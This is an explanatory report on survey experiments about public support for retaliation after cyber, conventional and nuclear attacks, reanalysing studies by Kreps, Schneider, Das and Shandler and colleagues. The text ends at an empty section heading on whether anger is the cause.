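# Public Support for Retaliation after Cyber, Physical and Covert Attacks: What Survey Experiments Show

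## What the experiments ask and how they measure the answer

In survey experiments on retaliation, researchers describe a fictional attack on a country to members of its public, randomly vary the description between groups, and ask how the government should respond. The work on cyberattacks is recent. Kreps and Das (2017) described their study, *Warring from the Virtual to the Real*, as the first known investigation of public attitudes toward cyber security.

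Suppose two attacks black out the same part of a country's power grid, harm the same number of people, and cause damage that takes equally long to repair. One attacker used malware, which is software written to disrupt or damage computers and the machines they control, and the other used explosives. Would the public want the same response to both?

The question matters for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening serious retaliation. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Hillary Clinton promised to treat cyberattacks "just like any other attack", and a Pentagon task force had used similar words in 2013. Such a threat works only if adversaries believe it. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider argued on the political science site Good Authority that a threat to answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons would be credible only if Americans widely supported carrying it out.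 How closely officials follow public opinion is a separate question.

Researchers use invented attacks because real ones are few and often secret, and because attackers choose the operations they expect to get away with. Restraint after such operations is therefore weak evidence of what would follow a destructive attack by a hostile state. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, counted only two cases in which a state had answered cyber operations with armed force, both against non-state groups: a US drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas cyber operatives in 2019. According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), academic studies find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, which scholars have attributed to the limited destruction that most cyberattacks cause.

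### Random assignment and treatment effects

In a vignette experiment, each respondent reads one version of a short scenario, the vignette, and the researchers vary its details. For example, a researcher might recruit 1,000 people and randomly assign each to one of two groups. Both groups read that a foreign state has cut the power to a large city for a week, at a cost of $2 billion. The control group, which serves as the baseline, reads that the attackers used explosives, while the treatment group reads that they used malware. Everyone then says whether the government should respond with airstrikes.

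Because people are assigned a version at random, the two groups will on average be alike in age, party and hawkishness, and also in traits the researcher did not measure. If the gap between their answers is too large to be due to chance, it must come from the wording. Each person normally sees only one version, because people who saw both would notice the difference and might adjust their second answer to fit the first.

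Say that 250 of the 500 people in the control group favour airstrikes, against 200 of the 500 in the treatment group. Support is 50% after explosives and 40% after malware, so the treatment effect of malware is minus 10 percentage points. (Relative to the baseline, that is a fall of 20%. Press reports sometimes mix up the two ways of stating it.)

A different 1,000 people would have given a somewhat different gap. The confidence interval measures this uncertainty, and for these numbers the 95% interval runs from about 4 to about 16 points. If the researcher repeated the survey many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true difference. Because this interval excludes zero, researchers would call the effect statistically significant at the 5% level. If each group had only 100 people and the results were still 50% and 40%, the interval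 would run from about 4 points in the opposite direction to about 24 points. The researcher could then no longer rule out that malware makes no difference, but she would not have shown that it makes none.

Kreps and Das varied four details of a scenario at once. They recruited 2,000 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told all of them about a cyberattack on the United States that intelligence officials linked to Russia. The attack either drained money from banks or caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants, with deaths from radiation. Its scale was either smaller or larger. Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" involved, and the assessment either had or lacked the support of both parties. This made sixteen versions, each read by roughly 125 people. In this arrangement, called a factorial design, the whole sample can be used to estimate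 the effect of each detail. To estimate the effect of bipartisan support, for example, Kreps and Das could compare the roughly 1,000 people who read that it existed with the roughly 1,000 who read that it did not, because the other three details were balanced across the two groups.

Kreps and Das found that the larger attacks raised support for airstrikes by almost 4 points, an effect that just missed significance at the 5% level. They commented that people seemed unable to distinguish between attacks that differed only by orders of magnitude, which is a stronger claim than the estimate supports. The result implies a 95% interval from about zero to about 8 points, so a modest effect of scale remains quite possible.

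Random assignment also doesn't show which change in a text affected people's answers. The bank and power-plant versions differed in the target, the presence of radiation and the number of dead. Kreps and Das acknowledged this problem and thought it nearly inevitable because they wanted to test the effect of American deaths.

A conjoint experiment extends the factorial design to more features. The researchers break an attack down into features such as the method, the target, the number of deaths, the identity of the attacker and the certainty of the evidence, and a computer picks a value for each at random. Five features with three possible values each make 243 different attacks. Respondents usually judge several attacks, often in pairs. To estimate the effect of malware compared with explosives, the researchers take average support for retaliation across all the attacks that used malware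 and subtract the average across all those that used explosives. They can then compare the effect of the method with the effect of deaths on the same scale. Each estimate is an average over many combinations, so it can hide differences between them. If malware reduced support only when nobody died, the main estimate would average that effect with the lack of one in deadly attacks, and the researchers would have to test for the interaction to detect it.

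### Attacks, authors and evidence

Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer complain in *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism* that the field lacks agreement about its key terms. One disputed term is "cyberattack". An article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM points out that most of what the popular media call cyberattacks is espionage, in which someone copies information that the owner still has. In this report, a cyberattack is an operation through computer networks that disrupts, damages or destroys, and spying alone does not count. *Thresholds for Cyberwar*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines the term more narrowly, as an act intended to cause damage, destruction or casualties, and treats the disruption of services and data as a grey area.

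A physical attack uses weapons, explosives or sabotage on site. Many studies call it conventional or kinetic, but the meaning of "kinetic" varies. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, use it for the method of attack, as the opposite of cyber. Kreps and Das use it for cyberattacks that kill, so the two studies compare different things.

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack, which people can make with more or less certainty. A covert attack is one whose perpetrator stays hidden or does not acknowledge it. Hedgecock and Sukin break covertness into two features that a vignette can vary, the certainty of attribution and its timing. Both can vary in physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. For example, saboteurs who blow up a transformer station at night may leave no trace, and a government could announce a cyberattack as it happens.

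Researchers also have to put into words how certain it is who carried out the attack. In the sixteen versions that Kreps and Das wrote, changing "probably" to "almost certainly" had no appreciable effect, and they suspected that respondents could not tell the phrases apart. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) propose a threshold, the level of certainty about the attacker that the public requires before it will support a given kind of response.

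### Wanting retaliation and wanting escalation

Retaliation is any action that the attacked state takes to punish the attacker, from economic sanctions to military strikes. Escalation is a response that crosses a threshold the first attack did not cross. For Borghard and Lonergan, a response crosses that threshold when at least one of the parties believes that the conflict has changed significantly. A state can escalate by inflicting more pain with the same kind of weapon or by using a new kind. They call the line between kinds of weapon a "firebreak", a term from the strategist Bernard Brodie. They call it cross-domain escalation when a state answers a cyberattack with bombs.

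An airstrike in reply to an airstrike is therefore retaliation, and if the two are of similar size it is not escalation. An airstrike in reply to malware is both retaliation and escalation. This complicates the invented example above, where both groups answered the same question about airstrikes. For people who had read about explosives, an airstrike would be close to a response in kind, but for people who had read about malware, it would cross the firebreak. Lower support in the malware group could mean that they thought the attack was less serious, or that they thought it was just as serious but did not want to be the first to use bombs.

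Findings about public support for retaliation after a cyberattack can depend heavily on which response the survey asks about. Kreps and Das asked about four: gathering more information, economic sanctions, a similar cyberattack on the perpetrator, and airstrikes. Deaths raised support for airstrikes by about 32 points but had no effect on support for sanctions or for a cyberattack in return. A survey that asked only about sanctions would have missed the effect of deaths. Overall support was also much higher for sanctions, at 76% to 90% depending on the party, than for airstrikes, which about a third of each party group supported.

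Some researchers average a person's support for several options, such as condemnation, sanctions, airstrikes and invasion, into a single score called an index. The index is less sensitive to the wording of any one question, but it may rise because people have moved from wanting no response to supporting condemnation, or from supporting sanctions to supporting war. It measures how much response people want, but readers also need the results for each option to see whether people want escalation.

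The options form a rough order of severity. Political scientists quoted in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) found that support for harsher options rises in a curve as people judge an attack to be more severe, with no sharp cutoff between severe attacks and lesser ones. If that is right, a yes-or-no question about airstrikes counts only the people whose judgement has passed a certain point and misses any change below it.

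### Three predictions

The effects-based view holds that the response to an attack depends on how much harm it did. Farrell and Glaser (2017), in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, find this logic implicit in the US approach to cybersecurity, which presumes that it matters little whether an attacker achieved a given effect by cyber or kinetic means. Kreps and Das expected the public to think similarly, and they used the term "notion of equivalence" for the idea that the response should be commensurate with the attack.

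On the means-based view, the response depends on how the attack was carried out, and a cyberattack draws a weaker demand for retaliation than a physical attack with the same consequences. Farrell and Glaser themselves offer one possible reason. They borrow the idea of a focal point, a conspicuous feature of a situation around which people's expectations settle without formal agreement. If people come to see cyber and physical weapons as different in kind, a state that moves from one to the other may appear to escalate even when the damage is identical. Kreps and Schneider suggest that a cyberattack may also frighten people less because there are no bombs or bullets to see.

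Hedgecock and Sukin propose covertness as an alternative to both views. They argue that people are less likely to support retaliation when they are unsure who attacked or learn of the attack late, and that this applies to physical attacks as much as to cyberattacks.

In its pure form, each view yields a different prediction for the power grid:

| What differs between the two versions | Effects-based view | Means-based view | Covertness view |
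|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or explosives; same damage, same evidence | No difference in support | Less support for retaliation after malware | No difference in support |
| Minor or severe damage; same method, same evidence | More support after severe damage | No difference in support | No difference in support |
| Attacker known at once, or only suspected months later; same method, same damage | No difference in support | No difference in support | Less support after doubt and delay |

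All three could be partly true, and an experiment that varies all the features can estimate how much each contributes. An experiment that varies only the method is harder to interpret, because most people associate malware with doubt about who attacked. Kreps and Schneider raised this problem about their own survey, noting that a cyberattacker is harder to identify than whoever launched an airstrike, and that deaths from a failed grid or water supply would come days later. If the vignette leaves out these details, respondents may fill them in, and those who read about malware will then imagine a slower attack whose source is less certain than those who read about bombs. Their lower support for retaliatory airstrikes would look like an effect of the method, though some or all of it came from covertness. To separate the two, researchers have to tell both groups how certain the evidence is and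 when it came to light.

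## Equal damage by cyber, conventional and nuclear attack

In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Journal of Cybersecurity, 2019), Kreps and Schneider varied both the method of an attack and the harm it did, so they could compare a cyberattack with a physical attack that had the same consequences. Later researchers, including Hedgecock and Sukin, cite the paper for the claim that the public is less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects.

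Kreps and Schneider first described the survey on Good Authority, before they published the paper and before the Trump administration released its Nuclear Posture Review in February 2018. The review was rumoured to threaten a nuclear response to a major cyberattack on American infrastructure. Kreps and Schneider used the survey to argue that the public would think such a response excessive.

### Nine versions of an attack on a power plant

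Kreps and Schneider recruited almost 1,100 US citizens on Mechanical Turk and had each of them read about a cyberattack, airstrikes or a nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure. Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The target was a power plant in the United States, and each means of attack was paired with each of three effects (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout), which made nine scenarios.

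The experiment has a factorial design, like the one Kreps and Das used. The researchers can hold the damage constant by comparing people who read that a cyberattack had killed Americans with people who read that an airstrike had. Schneider asked whether the means of attack or its effect mattered more for support for retaliation.

The design holds constant the damage that people read about, but they may not have believed it. Some of the nine combinations are hard to picture, such as a nuclear attack that does only economic harm or, in 2017, a cyberattack that killed thousands, because none ever had. People who doubted the text may have imagined a more familiar version of the attack, with deaths after a nuclear attack described as doing only economic harm, or less harm after a cyberattack described as killing thousands. Either change would make the means of attack look more important than it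 was.

### The size of the cyber discount

Among respondents who read about an attack that killed thousands of Americans, 42% supported airstrikes in return if it was a cyberattack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear. The cyber discount, the fall in support when the attack comes through computer networks, was 13 percentage points compared with the conventional attack, a relative drop of almost a quarter.

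| Means of attack (thousands killed) | Support for airstrikes | Difference from conventional attack | Approximate 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 42% | −13 points | −25 to −1 |
| Conventional | 55% | baseline | baseline |
| Nuclear | 62% | +7 points | −5 to +19 |

The intervals are rough. They assume that about 120 people read each of the nine scenarios and that each percentage comes from one of those groups. If so, the discount is just statistically significant, and its true size could be anything from negligible to twice the reported figure. The evidence for some discount is probably stronger than this one comparison suggests. Kreps and Schneider reported that Americans were "statistically less likely" to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same kind of consequences, and they could test that on all nine scenarios together.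 Pooling the scenarios gives more than 350 people for each means of attack, enough to detect a gap of about 7 points.

With 120 people in a group, the 42% and 55% figures each have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the first may not be a true minority or the second a true majority. Support for escalation was still substantial, with two in five people wanting airstrikes in response to malware.

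### Money, deaths and fallout

Kreps and Schneider stated the discount as a general finding, but the 13-point figure comes from attacks that killed thousands and may not apply to economic damage. Fewer people are likely to support airstrikes over lost money in the first place, since deaths raised support for airstrikes after a cyberattack by about 32 points in the earlier experiment by Kreps and Das. Suppose that only 20% supported airstrikes after a conventional attack with economic effects. Support after the equivalent cyberattack would be 7% if the discount is a fixed 13 points, or 15% if it is a quarter of the support after a conventional attack. Both rules give about 42% for the attacks that killed thousands.

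An experiment of this size could hardly show whether the discount is the same at every level of damage. That requires comparing two discounts, each with its own uncertainty. With 120 people per scenario, the two would have to differ by about 16 to 18 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If the discount were 13 points when people die and zero when they only lose money, the survey would probably miss the difference. The results do support an average discount across the scenarios and a measured discount for mass deaths.

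Support for airstrikes was 7 points higher after a nuclear attack than after a conventional one, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of 120. This result doesn't show that people see nuclear weapons as just another way to do the same damage. Airstrikes are a milder reply than a nuclear attacker might expect, and some of the 38% who did not support them may have wanted something harsher. The question also doesn't test for a nuclear firebreak, which would appear as a refusal to use nuclear weapons first. The most relevant comparison is whether people would answer a cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and Kreps and Schneider concluded that they would not. That fits the airstrike result, since most people would not support even conventional bombing in response to one.

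There is other evidence that Americans care about the kind of weapon as well as the harm it does. *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, summarises a conjoint experiment in which David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin asked Americans to judge military strikes. People preferred strikes with fewer civilian casualties, even if those strikes were somewhat less likely to succeed. The type of weapon still mattered when casualties and effectiveness were the same. These were judgements about using weapons, though, and a person who dislikes American use of a weapon might be especially angry when someone uses it on Americans.

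### Why people might stop at a line

The firebreak argument is that responding to a cyberattack with conventional weapons makes further escalation harder to limit. Suppose a foreign state uses malware to destroy a power plant and the United States responds with an airstrike. Before the airstrike, both sides could assume that the conflict would stay within computer networks. Afterward they can't, and the next obvious limit may be at a much higher level of violence. A person can think that the malware did as much harm as a bomb and still oppose bombing because she fears this escalation. Responding to an airstrike with an airstrike adds less of this risk.

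Schneider (2019), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, attributes such thresholds to the consequences states expect from crossing them, which may include retaliation, trouble at home, or condemnation for breaking a norm. She distinguishes where a threshold lies on the ladder of escalation from how strong it is. Some thresholds depend on the means, such as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and others on the effect, such as invading a country or attacking civilians. She says a threshold is strong when states have agreed what it is, when treaties set penalties for crossing it, and when it has a long precedent, as the non-use of nuclear weapons does. A threshold is also stronger when the actions that cross it are overt and do their damage directly.

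The line around cyberattacks has few of these supports. Attackers usually act in secret, and much of the harm is indirect, for instance when a hospital loses power. Schneider put cyber operations with violent effects among those whose place on the escalation ladder is uncertain. A weak line would probably hold back some people and not others, which is consistent with the drop from 55% to 42%. "Firebreak" is a strong word for this line, compared with the one between conventional and nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945.

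Support for airstrikes alone can't show whether people are observing a firebreak or simply think that cyberattacks are less serious. If they oppose airstrikes after a cyberattack because they don't want to move from cyber to conventional force, they should be willing to retaliate with a cyberattack. If they think that cyberattacks are less serious, their support should fall for every kind of response. Marks (2019), in the Washington Post newsletter *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, reported that many of the people Kreps and Schneider surveyed would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as an airstrike. This suggests that something besides a firebreak was holding people back, but Marks gave no percentages, so it's hard to know how strong the evidence is.

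### The explanations on offer

One possible explanation, reported by Marks, is that people often feared the United States would suffer more in a long cyber conflict because it depends on the internet far more than its adversaries do. Kreps and Schneider had made a similar point about governments on Good Authority, noting that a country like North Korea offers few digital targets. This fear would explain reluctance to retaliate with a cyberattack. It would explain reluctance to use airstrikes only if people expected the enemy to respond with more cyberattacks, which is possible, but nobody has shown that respondents reasoned that way.

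Kreps and Schneider also thought that Americans might not be able to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of 9/11. The cyberattacks people knew about had disrupted payments, meddled in elections or taken down websites without visibly killing anyone. If so, the discount would shrink after the first cyberattack that killed many people, but a survey at a single moment can't test that. There is a little evidence that a real attack would not change everyone's views in the same way. Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024), in *Fear over facts*, surveyed the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital, and found that they interpreted the event to fit what they already believed about cyberattacks.

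Another of their suggestions, that malware frightens people less because they can't see it, is plausible, but there is some evidence against it. In their literature review, Hedgecock and Sukin cited 2016 work by Gross and colleagues that found similar psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism. They concluded that it was not clear why the public treats the two kinds of attack differently. People may be equally frightened by both but less inclined to bomb someone after a cyberattack.

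The remaining explanations are doubt about the attacker and the delay before people die, both of which Kreps and Schneider raised as problems with their own survey. Hedgecock and Sukin later argued that covertness matters more than the means of attack. Jardine and colleagues found that Americans were less willing to retaliate when the evidence about the attacker was less certain, although this depended on the suspected country and the respondent's party. Doubt can therefore lower support, but it is unclear whether it did so for Kreps and Schneider, because their survey varied the means and effect of the attack, not attribution or timing.

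The survey doesn't separate any of these explanations from the others. Kreps and Schneider did invite respondents to comment in their own words, and found that cyberattacks affected people quite differently from physical ones. Such comments are useful for finding ideas to test, but each respondent saw only one attack, and someone who has read only about malware can't easily say how she would have felt about a bomb.

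### What a reader may add to the word "cyber"

A weapon's name carries many associations. *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative article about the conjoint experiment on military strikes, describes associations with controllability, civilian harm, escalation and legitimacy. For malware, the most obvious additional associations are probably doubt and delay, but there are others.

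People may want different levels of retaliation for equally damaging attacks because they infer different intent. Farrell and Glaser point out that even if a cyberattack and a kinetic attack are expected to do the same damage, the effects of the cyberattack may be much less predictable. The damage is known by the time the public is asked about retaliation, but this unpredictability may still affect how much people blame the attacker. A pilot who bombs a power plant knows roughly what will happen, whereas someone who releases malware may have meant to turn off the lights for an hour and killed thousands by mistake. Respondents who read the scenario this way would want less punishment for the same number of deaths, and the means of attack would matter to them only as evidence of intent.

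The attacks also differ in what could happen next. Bombers that have struck once can come back, and retaliatory airstrikes might destroy them. It's less clear what airstrikes would do about malware. Some people may have opposed airstrikes because they saw no military use for them, rather than because they thought the first attack was less serious or drew a line between types of weapons.

Americans do not necessarily see everything "cyber" as minor, however. When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which polls Americans on foreign policy, asked about helping Ukraine against Russia, 68% supported sanctions and 60% supported a ban on Russian imports, but far fewer supported cyberattacks on Russia. The Council thought people probably regard cyberattacks as a significant escalation, closer in severity to sending American troops to Ukraine than to economic measures. It also warned that the answers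 might reflect fear of a powerful opponent more than views about cyber warfare. If the Council's interpretation is right, Americans consider a cyberattack a serious step when their own government would carry it out, which fits poorly with the idea that they discount cyberattacks because they think them harmless.

How much these added assumptions weaken Kreps and Schneider's conclusion depends on how it is used. An official who wants to predict how the public would react to a typical cyberattack, in which nobody can name a suspect for weeks, may be content to let respondents assume doubt and delay, because both would be present in a real attack. If the attacker is instead known within hours and the victims die the same day, some of the discount could disappear, and the survey cannot show how much. The claim that people treat cyber means as different in themselves is the hardest to defend,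 because it requires every one of these assumptions to have been equal across the groups. The other experiments in this literature have the same problem in different forms.

### One sample of Americans

Workers on Mechanical Turk tend to be younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans as a whole, and all of them earn money online. The 13-point gap should still generalize better than the 42% who supported airstrikes, because it compares randomly assigned groups. The gap would be smaller in the whole population if older or more hawkish people make less of the difference between malware and bombs. People who are at ease with computers might also be less alarmed by malware than others are, or might understand better what it can do. The sample could therefore overstate or understate the gap, and it is too small to study subgroups in much detail.

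The survey also covers only Americans in 2017, who were asked to imagine an attack on their own soil. They had a very strong military and no experience of a deadly cyberattack, so Israelis or Estonians might answer differently, as might Americans today. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in more than one country, but its subject is terrorism. Members of the public also don't decide on airstrikes, and some military cadets did cross the firebreak in a later experiment.

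Kreps and Schneider surveyed only Americans, and asked them about an attack on the United States. Marks's newsletter presented their findings, alongside a Cato Institute study, as evidence that the United States could "hack back" at Russia or Iran with less risk of a war. But that risk depends largely on how Russians or Iranians would respond, which the survey did not measure. Its results are more relevant to what would happen next if they replied with a cyberattack and the American public had to decide whether to go further.

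A public reluctant to use force over a cyberattack helps to keep small exchanges from escalating, but makes it harder to threaten a rival who is considering a large attack. Schneider pointed out that US strategy needs two thresholds, a low one that protects American cyber operations from violent retaliation and a high one that deters a rival from a devastating cyberattack on the United States. An essay on War on the Rocks, a website about defence policy, used such experiments to support both its claim of an "escalation firebreak" and its doubts about deterrence. Kreps and Schneider told Marks's readers that deterrence needs "a willingness to escalate, which appears lacking in the cyber domain". In their own survey, 42% of respondents were willing to escalate after a cyberattack that had killed thousands.

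## Cyberattacks that kill and cyberattacks that do not

The survey by Kreps and Schneider was too small to show whether people discount a cyberattack equally when it kills people and when it does only financial damage. Shandler and colleagues took up that question in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (British Journal of Political Science, online 2021, print 2022). They concluded that the public wants as much retaliation for a deadly cyberattack as for a deadly bombing, but much less for a cyberattack that kills nobody. Their data show fairly clearly that deaths raise support for retaliation, but the evidence that deaths remove the discount is much weaker.

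### The railway clips

Respondents watched a television report instead of reading a vignette, which Shandler and colleagues thought was closer to how people really learn of an attack. The researchers commissioned four professional breaking-news clips about a terrorist attack on a railway. In two of them, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the other two, the attackers targeted the railway's headquarters and stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. For each outcome, one clip blamed a cyberattack and the other a conventional attack. The clips used the same presenter in all three countries and changed only the cities, the railway companies and the broadcaster's branding, which was NBC News for Americans, Sky News for the British and Channel 2 for Israelis.

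The researchers ran the experiment over four days in October 2018, using a different online panel in each country. Of the 2,028 people in the published total, 180 took part in a pilot and 1,848 in the main experiment, and 16 of those failed an attention check. People were randomly assigned to one of the four clips or to a control group that saw no clip, with between 116 and 138 people in each group in each country. For ethical reasons, the researchers turned away anyone with symptoms of post-traumatic stress or a recent trauma. This probably excluded some of the people with the most direct experience of violence, especially in Israel.

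After the clip, respondents rated possible responses from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely). The final scale averages the ratings for four of them: cyber strikes and missile strikes, each against military or civilian targets. The researchers dropped two diplomatic and economic items because a statistical check showed that answers to them followed a different pattern. The scale therefore measures support for attacking back, but doesn't separate support for cyber strikes from support for missile strikes.

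| Clip | United States | United Kingdom | Israel | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal conventional attack | 3.21 | 2.80 | 4.23 | 3.42 |
| Lethal cyberattack | 3.24 | 2.55 | 3.98 | 3.26 |
| Non-lethal conventional attack | 3.07 | 2.53 | 4.07 | 3.23 |
| Non-lethal cyberattack | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.64 | 3.02 |
| No clip | 3.45 | 2.61 | 4.23 | 3.33 |

Respondents' country affected their support for retaliation far more than the clip they watched. Israelis who had watched a non-lethal cyberattack wanted more retaliation than Americans or Britons who had watched a fatal derailment. Shandler and colleagues suggested that Israelis may find it easier to picture an enemy to strike, and that national attitudes to revenge differ.

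The clips had modest effects. Across the three countries, support for retaliation was 0.24 points higher after a lethal cyberattack than after a non-lethal one, on a scale whose top and bottom are five points apart. The largest gap, between the lethal conventional attack and the non-lethal cyberattack, was 0.39 points after adjustment for country, politics and other traits, about the same as the gap between men and women. Even after the lethal cyberattack, support averaged 3.26, a little below the middle of the scale, so the "strong support" that the paper reports is strong only in comparison with the other groups.

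### Does the discount vanish when people die?

Shandler and colleagues used the clip of the lethal conventional attack as the baseline. The lethal cyberattack scored 0.153 points lower (p = 0.079). If the two clips had the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Because the p-value was above the usual cutoff of 0.05, they treated the two as equal.

That misreads the statistics, and the paper's main claim depends on that misreading. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about a third of a point lower to almost exactly zero, so the data are at least as compatible with a moderate gap as with none. In the same analysis, the non-lethal conventional attack was 0.172 points below the baseline, with a p-value of 0.048, and the researchers counted that gap as real. Since the two gaps differ by 0.02 points, it makes little sense to say that deaths matter after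 a conventional attack but that the means of attack doesn't matter when people die.

A lethality threshold also implies that cyber means reduce support for retaliation more when an attack is non-lethal than when it is lethal. The reduction was 0.22 points for non-lethal attacks and 0.15 for lethal ones, but with groups of about 360 people, the margin of error on that 0.07-point difference is roughly 0.24. A simpler explanation fits the data equally well: cyber means and the absence of deaths each lower support somewhat, by similar amounts, and a non-lethal cyberattack combines the two reductions. When the researchers grouped the clips, they found that support was 0.19 points lower for cyber means and 0.21 points lower for non-lethal outcomes, both clearly significant.

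The pattern also differs between countries. In Britain and Israel, the lethal cyberattack scored 0.28 points below the lethal conventional one, a difference that fell just short of significance in each country. Combining the two countries would make the difference significant. Choosing countries after seeing the results is risky, but doing so here shows where the finding comes from. Only Americans scored the lethal cyberattack marginally higher than the lethal conventional attack, and their answers hardly varied between clips. In Britain, cyberattacks scored further below conventional attacks when the attacks were lethal than when they were not, the opposite of what we would expect if there were a threshold.

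The lethal and non-lethal clips also differ in more than deaths, since one shows a wrecked train and the other shows theft. Shandler and colleagues thought that people may associate the theft with ordinary cybercrime, which would explain the low support for missile strikes. If so, a cyberattack that burned out a city's transformers without hurting anybody might draw a response closer to the derailment than to the theft, but the experiment did not test this. The amount stolen was also small for a national emergency. The World reported that in another experiment, billions of dollars of economic damage led to calls for retaliation similar to those after deaths.

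The clips may also have differed in how much they revealed about the attacker. In describing the four versions, Shandler and colleagues mention a not-yet-identified perpetrator only for the cyberattacks. Jardine and colleagues found that uncertainty about the attacker lowers support for retaliation, so if the conventional clips left less doubt, that difference would explain part of the lower support after cyberattacks.

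### Hundreds or thousands dead

Kreps and Das's experiment described cyberattacks, blamed on Russia, that were much worse than a derailment. In the bank version, either hundreds of Americans lost $3 billion or thousands lost $30 billion. In the power-plant version, radiation killed either hundreds or thousands of people.

About a third of all respondents favoured airstrikes, and support was 32 points higher in the half of the sample that read about meltdowns than in the half that read about bank thefts. Support must therefore have been about 17% after the thefts and 49% after the meltdowns. Kreps and Schneider found a similar level, 42%, after a cyberattack that killed thousands. Deaths clearly had a large effect, though only about half of respondents wanted airstrikes even after a radiation disaster.

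The effect in the Kreps and Das experiment was much larger than the quarter of a point that Shandler and colleagues measured. This may be partly because the nuclear meltdown killed hundreds of people while the train derailment killed seven, and because a meltdown frightens people in ways a train crash does not. The outcome measures may also matter. Deaths did not affect support for a retaliatory cyberattack in the Kreps and Das experiment, and two of the four items on the railway scale are cyber strikes. If deaths had no effect on those items in the railway experiment either, averaging them with the missile items would have halved the apparent effect. Kreps and Das also named a nuclear-armed state as the attacker, while Shandler and colleagues showed terrorists. One would expect people to be more willing to strike terrorists, which makes it harder to attribute the weaker response to the derailment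 to the choice of enemy.

In both experiments, people responded more strongly to a cyberattack that killed than to one that did not. Kreps and Das cannot say whether a deadly cyberattack draws the same response as a deadly physical attack, because every version of their scenario was a cyberattack. It is also unclear from these experiments whether support jumps at the first death or rises gradually with the toll, because Kreps and Das compared no deaths with hundreds or thousands, and Shandler and colleagues compared none with seven. Testing this would require versions with one death, ten and a hundred.

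Agreement between the parties that Russia was responsible had a smaller effect, but it applied to more kinds of response. It raised support for sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack and airstrikes by about 6 points each. Kreps and Das suggested that such agreement has become so rare in American politics that people take it as a sign that the evidence is good.

That explanation is plausible, but the wording allows another. Every version said whether the parties agreed, so the 6-point difference may reflect support gained from agreement, support lost from open disagreement, or both. If it mostly reflects lost support, a president would need to keep the opposition from contesting the intelligence, but winning its public endorsement would add little.

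Party loyalty made less difference than Kreps and Das had expected. Democrats saw Russia as more hostile than Republicans did, but the two groups were about equally willing to back airstrikes. In written comments, some respondents worried about escalation with a nuclear power, and Kreps and Das suspected that this fear had evened out support between the parties.

### What a mediation analysis calculates

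Shandler and colleagues also proposed that attacks make people want retaliation by making them angry, not by making them feel anxious or personally threatened. They tested this with mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into the part that works through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. The first part is the indirect effect and the second is the direct effect.

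The calculation first estimates the treatment's effect on the mediator, anger. People who saw one of the cyber clips scored 0.658 points higher on a six-point anger scale than people who saw no clip. A second equation predicts support for retaliation from the clip and anger. Among people in the same group with similar politics, age and so on, each extra point of anger went with 0.153 more points of support. The indirect effect is the product of these two numbers, 0.658 × 0.153 = 0.10. The direct effect is the clip's coefficient in the second equation, and the two effects add up to the total.

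| Effect on support for retaliation | Cyber clips against no clip | Conventional clips against no clip |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in anger after the clip | 0.658 | 0.910 |
| Support gained per point of anger | 0.153 | 0.120 |
| Indirect effect, through anger | +0.100 | +0.109 |
| Direct effect, by other routes | −0.410 | −0.225 |
| Total effect | −0.309 | −0.115 |

Both indirect effects were statistically significant. When Shandler and colleagues tested anxiety or perceived threat instead of anger, they found no comparable link, even though the clips also raised anxiety. They concluded that anger accounted for a substantial portion of the increased support after an attack.

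The bottom row of the table contradicts this, because it shows no increase to explain. People who saw a cyberattack wanted less retaliation than people who saw nothing. The conventional clips also lowered support slightly, though chance could produce a drop of that size. At most, the analysis shows that support would have fallen further if the clips had not made people angry.

### The control group that imagined an attack

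The control group complicates the results. Its members saw no clip before saying how they would respond to an attack on their country, yet their average of 3.33 was almost as high as that of people who had watched a fatal conventional attack. Shandler and colleagues had not expected this, and suspected that people asked about an unspecified attack imagine a terrible one. They tested this in a follow-up experiment with 737 new respondents in the three countries, and found that the control group did have a high-casualty attack in mind, much like the lethal conventional one.

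This explains the odd result, and it also means that the control group cannot serve as a baseline. Its members were calm, but they were imagining a massacre when they gave their views. If we compare them with people who had watched a credit-card theft, we are comparing views on two different attacks, so we learn little about how seeing an attack affects a person's opinions.

Comparisons between the clips avoid this problem, and they suggest that anger matters less than the paper claims. Lethal cyberattacks left people 0.39 points angrier than non-lethal ones. If each point of anger really adds 0.153 points of support, anger explains about 0.06 of the 0.24-point difference in support, or a quarter. It explains even less of the gap between lethal cyber and lethal conventional attacks, which left people almost equally angry, so lower anger does not seem to be the main reason people treat cyberattacks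 more leniently.

### Whether anger is the cause

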